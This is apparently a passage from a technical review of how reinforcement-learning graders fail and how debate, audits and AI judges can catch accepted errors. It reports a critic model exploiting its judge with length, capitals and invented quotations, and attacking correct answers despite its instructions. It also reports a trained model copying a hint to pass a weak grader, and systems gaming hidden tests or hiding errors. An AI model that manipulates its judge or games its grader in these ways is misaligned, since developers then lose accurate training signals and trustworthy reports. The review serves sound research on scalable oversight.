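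The comparison isn't perfectly even. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning would itself delay exploitation, so it may account for some of the judge's stability, although it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. The experiment included three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer key. The researchers also warn that their statistics overstate how certain the two-point difference is, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

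Simpler changes didn't work. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions instead of rating one, Alice learned to exploit it faster. Asking her to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic, which suggests that Bob has to adapt to Alice. But Kenton and colleagues cite a best-of-n experiment in which adding a critic helped and optimizing the critic added little. The need for a trained critic may therefore depend on how hard Alice is optimized.

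The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A single criticism from Bob now helped less, but when Alice could reply to him, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a single criticism. Alice's reply did not make the normal judge more accurate.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training overrode the instruction and her accuracy peaked at about the same level. As the researchers acknowledge, this is only a mild test of debate against a model with bad intentions, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to overcome than a tendency learned in training.

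### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate adds a second participant that can manipulate the judge. In early runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized him for exceeding the limit. All the successful debate results depend on such a limit.

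Even then, Bob used bold text and capital letters to declare that Alice had made a catastrophic error. Against the weakened judge he often invented quotations from her solution. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking them, so he learned to attack them anyway. A word limit limits this behavior, but it also rules out long explanations, which a judge may need to understand a subtle mistake.

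Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another group's concurrent experiment. Alice's counterpart became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues point to the starting conditions to explain the difference. The other group's model had already nearly mastered an easier set of problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticizing, and they updated all of its parameters.

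That can't be the whole explanation, because their own Bob also exploited the judge until they limited how much he could write. In both experiments the critic exploited the judge when the rules allowed it, but the damage to the solutions differed. As with random errors, a judge that has become much too harsh can still train Alice in the right direction if it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. But once Bob wins almost every time whatever Alice writes, the judge accepts her correct and wrong solutions at nearly the same rate, which leaves her little to learn from.

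Debate adds no new labels, so it can help only if the critic finds flaws that the judge misses. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training the debaters. On three of five combinations of models and tasks, a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points, but it gave no benefit on the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

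Kenton and colleagues found that the second condition is hard to meet. Bob learned to classify solutions himself reasonably well when they trained him on the answer key, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that Bob's knowledge was not the main obstacle. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for him to learn from, or too hard to change.

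An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), gives some independent evidence that an opponent helps the judge. Training models to debate assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

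Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a definite answer. In mathematics, a judge can check the line a debater objects to. If the question is whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair, there may be no such line, and it is harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only persuasive. Developers most need AI judges for tasks like these, and Kenton and colleagues consider whether debate works on them the most critical open question.

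## Audits and information the grader lacks

Repair loops, refitted reward models and critics all give a grader new information, such as extra tests, labels or another model's knowledge. Searching for errors the grader accepted would take fewer resources if it used only what training already records, which includes every answer, verdict and model update. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method limited to this record can guarantee finding those errors. They also show how audits, in which a more trusted source checks accepted work, can supply the missing information.

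### When accepted errors displace correct answers

Moya and colleagues divide a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Their grader never changes, gives only a pass or a fail, and passes every correct answer. If p is the share of answers that pass, and q is the share of passing answers that are wrong, then

correct answers = p(1 − q)

accepted errors = pq.

Training raises p, but the reward doesn't depend on q. Suppose p rises from 60% to 80%. If q rises from 30% to 40%, the share of correct answers still grows, from 42% to 48%. If q instead rises to 50%, the share of correct answers falls to 40%.

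Whether q grows depends on how the model's weights link the three groups. For each group, take the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that logarithm fastest. Let C, E and R be the gradients for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps, q grows exactly when

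(E − C)·(C − R) + q|E − C|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, suppose rejected answers are untidy, correct ones are fairly tidy and accepted errors are the tidiest. A model that learns to be tidier will then move past the correct answers towards the accepted errors. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the same changes favour correct answers over accepted errors.

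The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common they are, the harder training pushes towards them. In the simplest case, the model has one answer in each group and a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so accepted errors become more likely relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of accepted answers.

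In simulations with a slightly richer model, Moya and colleagues varied both terms. At the start, two-thirds of the answers passed.

| Initial q | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rise |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rise, then fall |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fall |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rise |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rise briefly, then fall |

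The same grader with the same initial share of errors can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the rejected answers are like. But the condition applies only to the current point in training, because the gradients change as the model learns. Checking it also requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Suppose a model can answer a question with A, B or C. The grader passes A and B and fails C. Three possible versions of the truth fit these verdicts.

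| Answer | Grader's verdict | Truth 1 | Truth 2 | Truth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| B | Pass | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| C | Fail | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If we train the same model under each truth with the same random choices, its first answer is the same in all three runs, so the grader gives the same verdict and the algorithm makes the same update. The second answer is then also the same, and so on. However long training lasts, the three records are identical, and so are any gradients and probabilities computed from them.

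Three limits follow, the first of which concerns detection. An alarm that uses only the record must go off under both Truth 1 and Truth 2 or under neither. There are accepted errors only under Truth 2, so the alarm is wrong in one of the two cases.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Truth 2 and Truth 3 both include an accepted error, but every accepted answer that is correct under one is wrong under the other. Any prediction about A that is right under one is therefore wrong under the other. If the predictor guesses at random, its error rates under the two truths add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

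No correction based on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing accepted correct answers. Under Truth 2 it has to make B rarer without making A rarer, and under Truth 3 it has to make A rarer without making B rarer. The correction is the same in both cases, so it must fail in at least one.

The last limit also applies to penalties on divergence. If the model diverges from the original by K nats, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted can change by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats. This bound limits the damage, but the penalty doesn't distinguish changes within it that replace errors with correct answers from changes that do the reverse.

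The proof is simple because the truth never affects anything in the record. It is useful because it rules out more logging, longer runs and cleverer statistics as complete solutions. However, it concerns guarantees that hold for every truth compatible with the grader's verdicts, and developers nearly always know enough to exclude some of those truths. For example, if a program looks up the test's expected outputs in a table, anyone who reads it can see that it is wrong. Moya and colleagues cite a monitor that measures how much reasoning a model needs before it passes. This can work if real solutions take more reasoning than cheating, but that assumption comes from outside the record. Debate similarly relies on what the critic learned before training began.

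### Correcting training with audits

An audit of an accepted answer reveals whether it is really correct, which excludes every version of the truth that says otherwise. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training. Let g be the gradient of the share of answers that pass, and h the gradient of the share that are accepted errors. Ordinary training follows g. The correction takes h, removes the part that lies along g, and moves the model against what remains, h′:

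direction of training = g − λh′,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h′ is at right angles to g, the correction doesn't change how fast p is growing at that moment. Any accepted errors it removes must therefore be replaced by correct answers. The number of accepted errors falls if

λ|h′|² > h·g.

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase accepted errors. The correction can't work if h′ is zero. When almost every accepted answer is wrong, g and h point in nearly the same direction and h′ is close to zero, so developers have to start auditing before then.

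The main theorem assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model produces. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest. If developers audit each accepted answer with a known probability, they can also estimate h without bias by dividing each error they find by that probability. With a probability of one in four, each error counts four times. The estimate is noisy when the probability is low.

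To test the method, Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt. The grader checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair but mistakes in the earlier digits, so a model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Each run then had 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 320 answers in total. The results are averages over five runs, measured on new prompts.

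| Training | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | |
| Grader only | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

The model almost always cheated without the 72 labels and almost always did the task with them. Most of this improvement came from the labels. A simpler correction, which moved against h without removing the part along g, did slightly better by the end, with 98.4% correct under full auditing and 96.1% when about a quarter of accepted answers were audited. Removing that part mainly made the correction work sooner. After five rounds with full auditing, the version that removed it had reached 85.0% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

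The task was also unusually favourable because the model had already learned both to copy and to solve the problem, there was essentially one loophole, and every audit was correct. A few dozen labels can teach a model not to copy a hint, but they may be far too few when each error is different, as with the wrong programs that passed weak tests in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment. None of the reported runs trained only on the audited labels, without the grader, so they don't show how much the grader still contributed.

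### How many answers to audit

Audits can also measure how often a grader accepts wrong work. Suppose that 5% of accepted answers are wrong and that developers audit n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at n = 59. Estimating the rate takes many more audits. For a 95% chance of being within two percentage points of the true rate, the usual approximation gives

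n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457.

The last column of this table assumes that each audit takes an expert half an hour.

| Purpose | Audits | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one error if the rate is 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| Find at least one error if the rate is 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| Estimate a rate of 5% to within 2 points | 457 | 229 hours |
| Notice a rise from 5% to 7% | 2,200 before and 2,200 after | 2,200 hours |

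The last row, which allows a 20% chance of missing the rise, is the most relevant to premise 3 because a developer who wants to stop before quality falls has to notice small changes. A small audit can reveal a grader that is failing badly, but tracking a slow decline requires a larger one.

These numbers also assume a simple random sample and a rate near 5%. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious formula that holds for any rate and requires 4,612 audits to estimate the rate within two points. They also tested a way to reduce the number of audits by grouping answers by the model's confidence and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions was 2.46 points. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8, so grouping needs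 roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. The method works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, as long as it separates better answers from worse ones.

Scores from an AI judge can serve the same purpose. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), grouping answers by the judge's score captured most of the benefit. Using the scores again to correct the final estimate reduced its squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests.

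### How many labels a judge can save

A developer might hope to save much more by having an AI judge check every answer and using a few human labels to correct its bias. The standard method takes the judge's average score over a large sample, then adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) on a small random sample that both have marked. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that the method fails when the small sample isn't random, so auditing only the answers that users complain about would not work.

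Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the truth, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − r²),

even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge. They then proved that r² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, and at least half the time. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels.

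A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades makes at least as many mistakes as the model. At least half of the answers it rejects are therefore correct, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge passes 95% of its correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones. The judge is also right 90% of the time, but the squared correlation (r²) between its verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is only about 0.18. An audit that would have needed 500 labels without the judge still needs about 410 with it.

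In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They acknowledge that cleverer sampling can help somewhat and, more importantly, that the limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The result fits Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, and shows what developers lose on tasks where it isn't.

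Later work is mixed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds conditions under which a corrected judge gives more precise results than human labels alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes assigning more of the human labels to the kinds of answer where the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

Choi and colleagues tested newer models with a different correction, which estimates the judge's two pass rates from human labels. Of 56 judge-model pairings, only six needed fewer human labels than a direct audit on text questions, and none did on questions with images. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 30% fewer. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but correcting them took four times as many labels as a direct audit. In the six pairings that needed fewer labels,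 the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. The results partly reflect the choice of correction, because this one can do worse than a direct audit, while the best version of the standard method can't.

A judge may be much more useful for finding errors than for measuring an average. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, and that a mediocre judge flags 100 answers, of which 25 are wrong. Someone who audits flagged answers at random needs 11 audits for a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with 59 when sampling from all accepted answers. Auditing only flagged answers doesn't measure the overall error rate, and it misses any kind of error that the judge doesn't recognize. But one confirmed error is often enough to start repairing a test suite.

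### Experts, hidden tests and real outcomes

An audit is only as reliable as the source it uses for correct answers. Developers have three main sources to choose from, and none is fast, cheap and hard to game at once.

| Source | Delay | Price | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Hours to weeks | High for every answer | Work that looks right to reviewers |
| Hidden tests | Seconds to hours | High to write, low to run | Inferring the tests from repeated verdicts |
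| Real-world outcomes | Weeks to years | Low to observe, but failures can be costly | Faults that appear late or that nobody reports |

Experts can judge qualities nobody specified in advance, as the maintainers in METR's study did with code quality. But their verdicts vary, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that slow, inconsistent human labelling is a particular problem when evaluation has to run throughout training. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that executives face, adds that another group of experts would give different numbers. The evaluation also becomes harder to repeat for each new model as the organization loses access to the original experts.

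Hidden tests are consistent and can run throughout training, but each use can leak information about them. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals up to one bit, so 20 verdicts could in principle distinguish about a million possible sets of tests. Developers can slow the leak by reporting results rarely, or only as an average over many tasks. A hidden test can also share the visible tests' mistakes, especially if the same person wrote both from the same reference solution.

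Real-world outcomes are the closest to what people want. If a program is supposed to keep a warehouse stocked, empty shelves are clear evidence that the goal wasn't met. But outcomes usually come too late to guide training, and it may be unclear whether the program or a late delivery left the shelves empty. A system could also learn to influence what people record, for instance by making errors that customers don't notice. Outcomes are therefore most useful for checking faster sources, such as expert review. If programs that pass review keep failing in use, the developer learns that the reviewers are missing something.

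### When an audit becomes a reward

Moya and colleagues propose a correction that trains the model on the audit's verdicts, so the audit becomes part of what the model is optimized for. Their guarantee assumes exact audits, and they state that it doesn't cover audits with systematic errors. If auditors always miss a certain kind of mistake, the model is trained as if it were correct and can learn to make it more often.

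The impossibility proof then applies again to a combined grader that passes an answer only if both the original grader and the auditors would. The training record, even with every audit included, can't reveal the errors this combined grader accepts. A further audit could, but it would have its own blind spots, and the same regress affects any chain of graders.

Still, the combined grader can be much better than the original. Auditors check only answers that the grader has passed, so their blind spots matter only where the grader shares them. If the grader misses 5% of wrong answers and the auditors would miss a tenth of those, only 0.5% would get past both, though optimization will favour those answers. Auditors can also investigate a suspicious answer in more depth, which a fixed grader can't.

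Developers can keep some audits out of training. With 500 audits, they might use 400 to correct the model and reserve 100 to measure the result. If none of the 100 finds an error, the rate of errors that these auditors can recognize is probably below 3%. To learn about errors the auditors can't recognize, developers would need a different source of truth for the reserved audits. They would also have to use the results sparingly, because choosing among many versions of the model by their audit results would put optimization pressure on those audits too.
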